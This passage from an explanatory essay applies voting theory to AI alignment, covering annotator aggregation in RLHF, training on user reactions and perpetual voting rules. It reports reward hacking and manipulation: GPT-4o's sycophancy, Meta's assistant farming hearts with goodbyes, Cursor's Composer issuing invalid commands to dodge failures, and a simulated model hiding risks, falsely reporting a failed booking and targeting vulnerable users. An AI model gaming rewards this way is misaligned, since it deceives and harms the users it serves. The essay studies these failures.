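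The leximax rule satisfies Pareto efficiency and majority consistency, but it suits streams poorly because merging two batches of rankings that each produce the same full ranking can produce a different one. A linear version of Kemeny's rule avoids this problem but violates Pareto efficiency, and adding a Pareto requirement brings the problem back. The leximax rule also determines only the order of the answers, although the size of the gaps between their rewards affects how the policy changes.

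Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into a part caused by features too coarse to distinguish answers and a part caused by preferences that no scores can fit. In the previous section's cycle of two-thirds majorities, the best fit is an even split on every pair. If the features cannot distinguish the first answer from the third, their conflicting results against the second average out, which hides the cycle. The best prediction is still an even split, so more detailed features would change the cause of the loss in this example but not the total.

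In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, a medium number of features often gave the lowest total loss. If data were unlimited and the model could turn features into scores in any way, adding features could not raise the lowest possible loss, because the model could leave the extra ones unused. The advantage of a medium number therefore probably comes from limits on the data, the training or how the model can turn features into scores.

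### Which annotators to include

The choice of annotators can change the ranking as much as the choice of answers. With the three colours equally common, red comes first whenever red supporters make up more than a third of the annotators. In the example, they make up 40 per cent of the population, but in a random sample of 50 people their share would fall below a third about one time in six, and blue would win. Recruiting more people would reduce this risk, but not the bias if red supporters are less likely to sign up.

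Developers also decide whose answers to discard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two sets of human feedback and found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's view of what was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points. If inconsistency were only random noise, removing these annotators should have made much less difference on average. The paper argues that researchers should check whether an annotator's responses express stable preferences before deciding how to combine them. That is sensible, but filtering for consistency may exclude people who are undecided rather than careless.

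### Annotators with something to gain

Annotators may also misreport their preferences to influence the policy. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a policy they like better by doing so. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study annotators whose preferences are linear in known features and show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences aren't strategyproof. With one of these methods, a single annotator who disagrees with everyone else can pretend to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. In the worst case, this destroys almost all the benefit the policy could have provided.

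Removing every incentive to misreport also limits the welfare a method can guarantee. With k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. The proof treats the choice of policy as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies here that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or choose only between two fixed options. With 100 annotators, always following one of them could mean ignoring the preferences of the other 99.

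Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the policy can adjust the average level of each feature independently. Their method estimates each annotator's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. The median limits exaggeration, as it did for the ratings out of 10 in the first section, because an annotator who is already above the median cannot raise it by claiming a more extreme view. A small incentive to misreport remains but shrinks as each annotator labels more pairs. However, the method's welfare guarantee requires the number of labels per annotator to grow faster than the square of the number of annotators, so each member of a large panel would have to label a very large number of pairs.

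Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that developers already know each person's reported weights and ask how to combine them. They summarise a policy by its impact. For a choice between two answers whose features differ by the vector α, let P be the policy's probability of giving the first answer. The impact is the average of

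α × (P − ½)

over the choices that the deployed model will face. Multiplying a person's weights by the corresponding parts of the impact and adding the results gives that person's benefit, compared with choosing at random.

Because benefits are linear in the impact, developers can maximise total welfare by standard methods and limit how much any person or group may lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate such policies with real preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems and language model answers.

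They also identify two strategyproof rules. One holds a separate vote on each choice, and the other follows the preferences of a randomly chosen person. Suppose two people each gain 1 unit from answer X rather than Y, and a third loses 5. Y maximises total welfare, but if developers add up the reported benefits, the first two can get X chosen by claiming to gain 3 each. In a vote, exaggerating has no effect, but X wins and total welfare is 3 lower than with Y. Following a random person selects X two times in three, so the average loss is 2.

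Both approaches require knowing which labels came from the same person. They can still satisfy anonymity in the voting sense, because the median and the vote treat everyone alike.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Comparisons don't record how much people care, so even honest ones may not identify the best answer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the highest average utility, while one with a distortion of 5 may achieve only a fifth of it.

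Utilities in this model lie between 0 and 1. Each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, so someone who values two answers at u and v prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−η(u − v)))

A higher η makes choices more predictable. If η is 10, a difference of 1 in utility makes the choice almost certain, while a difference of 0.02 gives only a 55 per cent chance of choosing the better answer.

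Suppose η is 10 and there are two answers, A and B. For 9 per cent of users, A has a utility of 1 and B has a utility of 0. For the other 91 per cent, A has a utility of 0 and B has a utility of 0.02. B wins just over half of all comparisons, but its average utility is only 0.018, a fifth of A's 0.09. Choosing A whenever the result is this close would be no safer than choosing B, because the same win rate could come from a population in which the roles are reversed.

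This example illustrates a general limit. With one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least

(η / 2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is about 2.5 when η is 5 and about 5 when η is 10. The table gives the main bounds as η becomes large.

| Method | No limit on how far the policy may move | Policy must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |
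| RLHF | At least about η, at most a constant times η² | Can grow exponentially with η |
| Nash learning, which optimises pairwise preferences directly | About η/2 | About η/2 |

Keeping the policy close to the original model, which is meant to make RLHF safer, can greatly increase the distortion. Under this limit, the policy depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order, but the Borda theorem guarantees only the order. If developers also choose the two answers in each pair in a correlated way, for instance by mostly comparing answers with revised versions of themselves, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound for a given η.

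These are worst cases, and ordinary populations may do far better. If people always chose the answer they preferred, even by the smallest margin, as classical voting theory assumes, the unavoidable distortion would grow with the number of answers. In this model it doesn't, because people's choices are partly random, so more lopsided results indicate stronger preferences.

According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, if those preferences have a suitable structure. How long people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. But extra comparisons help only if the method tracks which answers came from the same person. Standard RLHF pools all the answers, so the η/2 limit still applies however many comparisons each person makes.

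## User reactions as a training signal: GPT-4o and Meta's chat characters

Annotators in RLHF choose between two answers, but a chatbot's users usually see only one. They can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but far more often they press neither. Their reactions cost developers almost nothing and come from the people who use the system. But with no second answer for comparison, the reward model has to predict how likely a single answer is to get a reaction.

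### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to help the model make better use of fresh data, ChatGPT's memory of each user and user feedback. To use the feedback, the developers added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

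The new version did well in OpenAI's offline tests and in a small A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, so the company was partly judging the model by the same kind of signal that had helped to train it.

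After the release, ChatGPT flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI says each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's account includes no experiment that removes one change at a time, so the thumbs signal's contribution is unknown.

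In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI also decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests look good. In voting terms, this gives expert testers something like a veto over a favourable vote by users.

Some people in the field suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4o flattering on purpose. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, considers the flattery a training and evaluation error, and suggests that the reward model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was too easy to over-optimise.

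### How a second signal changes the ranking

Developers can combine reward signals in a weighted sum, as X does with predicted reactions. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs reward has a weight of w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.2w and 0.7 + 0.9w. The flattering answer scores higher when w exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

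The last column of the table uses the idealised formula from the section on annotator comparisons, with β = 10 and two answers that were equally likely before training.

| Weight on thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Chance of the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 29% |
| 0.43 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 77% |

Flattery becomes much more common well before the flattering answer earns a higher reward than the frank one. When the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, the frank answer still has the higher reward, but the policy flatters almost six times as often as it did without the signal.

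In the same example, two changes that each pass testing alone can fail when combined. A thumbs weight of 0.3 gives the flattering answer an extra 0.21 relative to the frank one, less than the initial gap of 0.3. Suppose another change, perhaps to memory, favours flattery by 0.15. A developer who tests either change alone will find the frank answer ahead, but with both changes the flattering answer leads by 0.06.

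A weight also means little unless the signals share a scale, because doubling the spread of the thumbs scores has the same effect as doubling their weight. Developers could avoid this problem by ranking the answers under each signal and combining the rankings, but if two signals ranked two answers in opposite orders, the answers would tie.

Meta has measured the effect of giving user reactions more weight in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of the Meta AI assistant with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They varied only the weight on a third reward, the predicted chance that a user would give the reply a heart emoji. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

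| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users put a heart on only about one reply in a thousand, so an increase of 28 per cent means roughly 280 more hearts per million replies. The estimate for the middle version is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 18.7 per cent. The true range is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many.

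People often give a heart when a conversation ends warmly, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The reward model nevertheless predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave them. But users gave hearts largely for tone. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal.

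### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

Meta gave user reactions a smaller role in another product, which lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the language model behind it. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by April 2025. The aim throughout was to increase engagement, and each version went through roughly the same cycle:

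1. Meta filters logged conversations for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicate prompts and draws a sample that meets a set of quotas.
2. Annotators rank pairs of replies by how engaging they are and rewrite poor ones.
3. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from the annotators' choices. Separate models learn to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes.
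4. The system generates several replies to each sampled prompt and keeps the best one if its score is high enough. The chat model trains on these replies and then goes through reinforcement learning.
5. An A/B test compares the new version with the current one for seven days. If Meta adopts the new version, its conversations supply the next sample.

Users' conversations therefore determine which situations the model trains on, while annotators mostly decide which reply is better.

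The quotas in the first step affect whose conversations count:

| Quota or criterion | Effect on influence |
|---|---|
| No character may supply more than 3% of conversations | Fans of popular characters count for less |
| At least 10% of samples are first turns | Newcomers and people who try a character once count for more |
| Balance across regions and languages | Small language groups keep some influence |
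| Balance between short and long conversations | Heavy users cannot fill the whole sample |
| Priority for prompts that give clear training signals | People who write clearly may count for more |

Suppose one character attracts 20 per cent of all conversations and no other character reaches the 3 per cent cap. A conversation with the popular character is then only about an eighth as likely to enter the sample as any other. The cap protects fans of minor characters from a large majority, but it treats users differently depending on which character they chose. Meta's published list has no cap for individual users, so someone who talks to many characters all day could still supply far more than one person's share.

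Removing near-duplicates has a similar effect. If a thousand people send almost the same message, the sample may keep only a few copies. This limits the influence of clones, as the reweighting method of Procaccia and colleagues does, but it also discards evidence that the request is common.

Meta kept old annotations instead of gradually phasing them out. A reward model trained on data up to late September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5 per cent of the choices in the September batch but only 57.2 per cent in October's. Adding the October data to training raised accuracy on that batch to 72.1 per cent and barely changed accuracy on September's. The old annotations were incomplete but didn't conflict with the new ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this consistency to keeping the annotators' instructions nearly constant.

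The researchers also tested whether to discard pairs of replies on which annotators disagreed. Three annotators judged each pair, and the researchers trained one reward model only on unanimous judgments and another on one randomly chosen judgment per pair. The two models were about equally accurate on pairs where all three annotators agreed, at 70.9 and 71.0 per cent. Collecting three judgments and keeping only the unanimous ones therefore did not clearly improve training, although the unanimous pairs were much better for measuring progress.

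### Engagement gains and the failure of version 12

Meta measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is how regularly the average user engages during the test week, and depth is how much people engage if they engage at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved both. The table gives three examples, each compared with the version in use at the time.

| Version | Breadth | Depth |
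|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Depth can fall even if nobody loses interest. If 100 people send ten messages each and a new version attracts 20 more who send four each, the average drops from ten to nine. That is unlikely to explain version 12, because its breadth hardly changed.

The reward model's scores had suggested that version 12 would be a great success. On prompts from user traffic, its replies scored higher than the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. On internal traffic the figure was only 43.7 per cent. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chat model towards unusual replies, which the reward model could no longer score reliably. Emoji use also rose sharply around versions 11 and 12.

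Meta now treats a large gap between the two figures as a warning, and aims for a win rate of around 60 per cent and no more than 65. The next three versions kept to this limit, and engagement rose again. The exact limit is little more than a rule of thumb, since there was only one clear failure, but it is sound to treat a surprisingly high win rate from the reward model as a sign that the model may be wrong about what users prefer.

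A habit can become more common in a chat model's replies even if the reward model doesn't favour it. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them. The chat model's average emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. In a live system, previous versions of the same model wrote some of those earlier turns.

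### Why Meta used reactions to select data

Nie and colleagues found four biases in user reactions. People often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-up scores long answers higher than useful questions. Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, where compliments and good wishes are common. The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can base its score on the activity instead of the quality of the reply. Finally, reactions partly reflect how the user felt about earlier turns.

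Differences in how much approval activities attract largely cancel out when a developer compares two replies to the same message. They become a problem if a reply can steer the conversation towards an activity that attracts more approval. Reinforcement learning can find such replies and make them more common.

Meta therefore used only two of the predictions, the chance of a thumbs-up and the chance of another message, and only to help choose training examples from replies the system had already generated. Choosing from a short list limits how much harm a bad signal can do in a single round. If 1 per cent of replies end with an unnecessary goodbye, and the selection always favours goodbyes, picking the best of four raises their share to at most 3.9 per cent. But if the model then reproduces the selected replies exactly, a second round could raise the share to 15 per cent and a third to 47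 per cent. Han and colleagues selected the best of four replies repeatedly during training, and their assistant still learned to say goodbye too often.

### The people who don't react

Only a small, self-selected fraction of users react. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a chatbot with 34 per cent positive feedback and an estimated true satisfaction rate of 83 per cent. For both figures to be correct, dissatisfied users would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to leave feedback as satisfied ones.

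Reweighting by topic can correct part of the bias. Suppose coding makes up 20 per cent of conversations but 60 per cent of ratings, and users approve of 30 per cent of the coding responses they rate and 80 per cent of the others. The raw approval rate is 50 per cent. Weighting the topics by their share of conversations raises it to 70 per cent. This figure is accurate only if, within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating.

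Morandi and Viswanathan relax that assumption by adding estimates of how readily each group responds. In tests with simulated feedback, their method missed the true satisfaction rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 points for the raw average. Without good prior estimates of the response rates, similar methods were off by 22 to 33 points. From the ratings alone, a developer cannot tell an unpopular chatbot from a popular one whose happy users stay silent. The developer could find out by surveying users from a random sample of conversations, including those that drew no reaction.

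The same difficulty affects indirect signals such as copying an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that people copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. Suppose 60 per cent of users like a factual answer and half of those copy it, while 90 per cent like a chatty reply and one in twenty of those copies it. The copying rates are 30 and 4.5 per cent, so a reward model that treats not copying as disapproval would rank the chatty reply far lower, even though more users liked it. The researchers' method estimates satisfaction and willingness to act separately. Their proof that this removes the bias holds only if those estimates are right, and they tested the method on simulated reactions.

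The people who do react may also want things that the developer doesn't. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied written praise and complaints in two sets of chat logs. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people praised the chatbot for fulfilling inappropriate requests. ChatGPT's feedback features also encourage simple, frequent comments on performance, according to *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024). OpenAI cannot tell from a thumbs-down alone whether an answer was false, rude or merely unwelcome.

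### Coding assistants retrained within hours

The code editor Cursor uses reactions that programmers give in the course of their work. Its Tab feature suggests edits, which they can accept with a keypress. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new version and collecting data for the next took one and a half to two hours.

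They illustrate the reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

One acceptance counts as much as three rejections, so the model should make a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Changing that ratio would change how often the editor interrupts programmers. The version trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, but programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1 per cent.

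By March 2026 Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks, and could release a new version every five hours. In A/B tests, Composer's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. An edit's survival is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has had time to find out whether the code works.

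Even so, the model learned to avoid bad ratings without doing better work, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor then changed the reward to correct this.

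### Approval now and approval later

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, quoted by Lambert, suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. An outside annotator has less reason to prefer an answer that says the user was right in an argument.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how flattery affects people. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so a reward based on their ratings would favour the sycophantic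 version.

The experiment measured people's views immediately after the conversation, so it doesn't show that they would later regret their ratings. It does show that the ratings leave out someone the conversation affects, since the other person in the quarrel may lose an apology but can't rate the conversation.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, contains some evidence of regret. Users gave more thumbs-up than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or handing their decisions to the AI. In a few cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to say the words had not felt like their own. Asking users again a week later might catch cases like these. But most of the people who had acted on false beliefs endorsed by Claude still held those beliefs, so a later survey would probably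 record satisfaction.

### Systems that change the preferences they measure

A system rewarded for people's reactions can increase its reward by giving better answers or by changing what people approve of. Suppose a user has a 60 per cent chance of liking a balanced answer and a 50 per cent chance of liking a flattering one. Each flattering answer makes the user more used to flattery and raises the chance of liking the next one by five percentage points. A system optimised only for the next reaction gives balanced answers. Over ten answers, though, balanced answers get 6 thumbs-up on average and flattering ones get 7.25. Flattery gets more thumbs-up on average in any conversation of more than five answers.

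OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could therefore reduce regret but increase the reward for influencing users. Meta trained its chat characters on one reply at a time, which limits this incentive. It then chose between versions by their effect on engagement over a week, which can also rise if a version changes users' habits.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observed such influence in simulations. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so the trained model learned to leave out the risks. In another, a flight-booking tool failed without the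 user seeing it, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only a small fraction of users easy to manipulate. Even when this group was 2 per cent of the population, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. A well-informed majority does not protect these users, because only one person rates each answer. Average ratings would improve, and the trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The vulnerable users were probably easier to spot in the simulation than they would be in reality, since the researchers had written signs of gullibility into their background information.

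Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The field experiment on X's algorithmic feed suggests a way to detect such influence in a live product. A developer could keep a randomly chosen group of users on a version that isn't trained on reactions, then ask both groups the same questions some months later. If users of the version trained on reactions had come to prefer more flattery than the first group, the developer would know that the system had changed their preferences. It would still have to decide whether to follow users' original preferences or their current ones.

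## Perpetual voting: fairness across repeated decisions

A chatbot answers the same kinds of question repeatedly, and a feed fills the same places on the screen every day. Suppose each decision has two options, and the same 51 people out of 100 always prefer one while the other 49 prefer the other. Majority voting and the Borda count both choose the option preferred by the 51 every time. Each result is easy to defend on its own, but it is hard to defend a whole series in which 49 people never get what they want.

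*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) proposed rules that base each decision partly on which voters lost earlier ones. A fixed group of voters makes one decision per round. The options and the voters' opinions may change between rounds, and nobody knows the later rounds in advance. Voters mark every option they approve of, and a voter counts as satisfied if one of those options wins.

### Giving past losers more weight

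One of Lackner's rules gives each voter a weight of 1/(1 + s), where s is the number of earlier rounds that satisfied the voter. The option whose supporters have the largest total weight wins. In this example, three people want pizza every day, two want sushi, and ties go to pizza.

| Round | Weight for pizza | Weight for sushi | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Pizza |
| 2 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Sushi |
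| 3 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | Pizza |
| 4 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | Pizza, on the tie-break |
| 5 | 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | Sushi |

In each five-round cycle, pizza wins three times and sushi twice, in proportion to their support. As with Community Notes, anonymity does not hold within a single round but does hold over complete histories.

### Three principles for a series of decisions

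Lackner defines three principles that apply only to repeated decisions. Simple proportionality requires that if n voters each approve of one option and never change their minds, each option wins as many times over n rounds as it has supporters. Independence of uncontroversial decisions requires that adding a round in which everyone agrees on a single option not change any other result. Otherwise, someone could influence a contested decision by putting easy ones on the agenda first. A dry spell is a run of rounds in which a voter is never satisfied, and a rule has bounded dry spells if their length has a limit that depends only on the number of voters.

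The 1/(1 + s) rule satisfies only the first principle. Suppose the five diners agree on 99 lunches before they start voting on dinner. Everyone then has a weight of 1/100, and one more win barely changes it. Pizza wins the first 51 dinners, whereas without the lunches the sushi supporters never lose more than twice in a row. More lunches would make their losing streak longer.

Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting: The Axiomatic Lens*, extended the comparison to more rules. The table combines their results with Lackner's.

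| Rule | How it works | Simple proportionality | Independence | Bounded dry spells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Most approvals win each round | No | Yes | No |
| Perpetual PAV | Weight 1/(1 + s) | Yes | No | No |
| Perpetual Reset | Weight grows by 1 after a loss and returns to 1 after a win | No | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Quota | Weight is the voter's shortfall from a proportional share | Yes | Yes | No |
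| Perpetual Phragmén | Supporters share the cost of each win | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rotating dictator | Voters take turns to decide alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Consensus | Winners pay for their win out of their weight | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under Perpetual Consensus, every voter gains 1 unit of weight per round, and those who approved of the winner split a deduction equal to the number of voters. Voters whose weight is zero or below don't count in the vote and don't share the deduction. In the dinner example, pizza and sushi alternate for five rounds, starting with pizza, and everyone's weight is then back at 1. If all five voters agree on a meal, each gains 1 and loses 1, so their weights stay the same.

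Applied literally, however, Lackner's formula can violate independence. After the fourth dinner, the sushi supporters have a weight of exactly 0, so the formula would deduct nothing from them for a unanimous lunch at that point. Adding this lunch changes the sixth dinner from pizza to sushi. Deducting weight from everyone who approved of the winner, whatever their current weight, would prevent this.

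A rule can limit dry spells and still allow long ones. With 20 voters, Perpetual Reset rules out a run of 38 losses and Perpetual Phragmén a run of 39, but Lackner's bound for Perpetual Consensus is 115. The rotating dictator has the best possible limit, since everyone decides once in every 20 rounds, but it ignores 19 of the 20 voters in each round. Lackner and Maly also prove that a rule needs some information about when voters won to bound dry spells. It cannot do so if its weights depend only on how often each voter has won, or only on how often each has lost.

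### How often everyone can win

No rule can give every individual a fair share when opinions vary freely. For example, eight people vote on three yes-or-no questions, and each holds a different one of the eight possible combinations of views. Whatever the results, one person disagrees with all three, even though half the group held that person's view on each question. Lackner's proof generalises this case.

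In *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025) asked when a rule can still keep everyone's losses low. Their answer depends on the conflict number C. A group is in conflict in any round where its members have no option they all approve of. C is the largest number of rounds in which any one group is in conflict, counting only groups with no more members than there are options. If one person always approves only pizza and another only curry, C equals the number of rounds T, and one of the two must lose in at least half the rounds.

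If C grows more slowly than T, some method keeps every voter's share of lost rounds shrinking towards zero. With m options and N voters, the number of losses per voter is at most

T^(1 − 1/m) × C^(1/m)

times logarithmic factors. For two options and a fixed C, losses therefore grow roughly with the square root of T, and no method can achieve a slower growth rate. The only known way to find this method is an impractically long search. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also give a practical rule, which multiplies a voter's weight by a fixed factor slightly above 1 after each loss and chooses the option that adds least to the total weight. Its losses are at most a constant times

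T^(1 − 1/(m + 1)) × (C × m × ln N)^(1/(m + 1))

With two options, this grows with T^(2/3). Over 10,000 rounds, T^(1/2) is 100 and T^(2/3) is about 460, before multiplying by the other factors.

Approval voting can do far worse, even when conflict is rare. Suppose Ann always wants A, and in each round a new pair of people insists on B while everyone else accepts either. No two people conflict more than once, but Ann loses every round by one vote. Even a rule that always favours the person with the most losses can leave someone dissatisfied in half the rounds.

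### Representation for groups that agree

A proportional share is easier to guarantee to groups. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, say that a group agrees in a round if all its members approve of some common option. A group that makes up a share α of the voters and agrees in r rounds is owed α × r wins, rounded down. Justified representation over time comes in three strengths:

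- The basic version requires that a group owed at least one win have at least one round in which some member approves of the winner.
- The proportional version requires as many such rounds as the group is owed, though different members may be satisfied in different rounds.
- The extended version requires that at least one member personally approve of that many winners.

Chandak and colleagues illustrate the difference with four voters and eight rounds. In every round, the first voter approves of a and b, and the second approves of a and c. The other two voters both approve of d for six rounds and then disagree. The first two voters are owed four wins as a pair, and the other two are owed three. The sequence b, b, c, c, d, d, e, f meets the proportional version but fails the extended version, because the first two voters each approve of only two of the results. Choosing d four times and then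 a four times meets the extended version.

How much a rule can guarantee depends on how much it can take into account in advance.

| Rule | Advance information | Strongest guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetual Phragmén | None | Proportional version |
| Method of Equal Shares | The number of rounds | Extended version, but only for groups that agree in every round |
| Proportional Approval Voting | Every ballot in every round | Extended version |

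Perpetual Phragmén assigns each win a load of 1, shared among its supporters, and chooses the option whose supporters would end up with the lowest accumulated load per person. In the dinner example, pizza would add a third to each supporter's load and sushi a half, so pizza wins first. The five results are the same as under the 1/(1 + s) rule. The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter a fixed budget for the whole series, so it can set the price of a win only if the number of rounds is known. A stream has no known end, so only Perpetual Phragmén of the three applies directly. It is an open problem whether any rule can achieve the extended version without knowing the number of rounds, even for groups that always agree.

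Proportional representation can reduce total satisfaction. Over five dinners, majority voting satisfies 15 of the 25 individual wishes, while the proportional sequence satisfies 13. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) shows that the worst-case loss from requiring the basic version of proportionality disappears once rounds far outnumber voters. Under the two stronger versions, the highest possible total satisfaction can still exceed the highest proportional total by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of voters, even when rounds increase in proportion to voters.

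### Hiding a win to gain influence later

Rules that compensate voters for past losses give them a reason to misreport their preferences so that they appear to have lost. Suppose three people all want the same film on Monday, and each wants a different one on Tuesday. Under Perpetual Phragmén, each takes on a third of the load for Monday's film, and a tie-break decides Tuesday's. Someone who would lose the tie-break can instead vote for another film on Monday. The popular film still wins, the other two take on half the load each, and the person with no load gets their choice on Tuesday.

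Borodin and Lueger (2026) therefore study a weaker requirement than full strategyproofness in *Online Temporal Voting*. A rule is online strategyproof if no voter can get a better result in the current round by misreporting, given the earlier rounds and everyone else's ballots. Perpetual Phragmén, the Method of Equal Shares and every rule that adds up voters' current weights are online strategyproof. The film example doesn't violate this requirement, because the gain comes a day later. Online strategyproofness offers useful protection when people care mainly about the current round or can't predict later options. It offers less protection against an annotator with a long contract and a consistent agenda.

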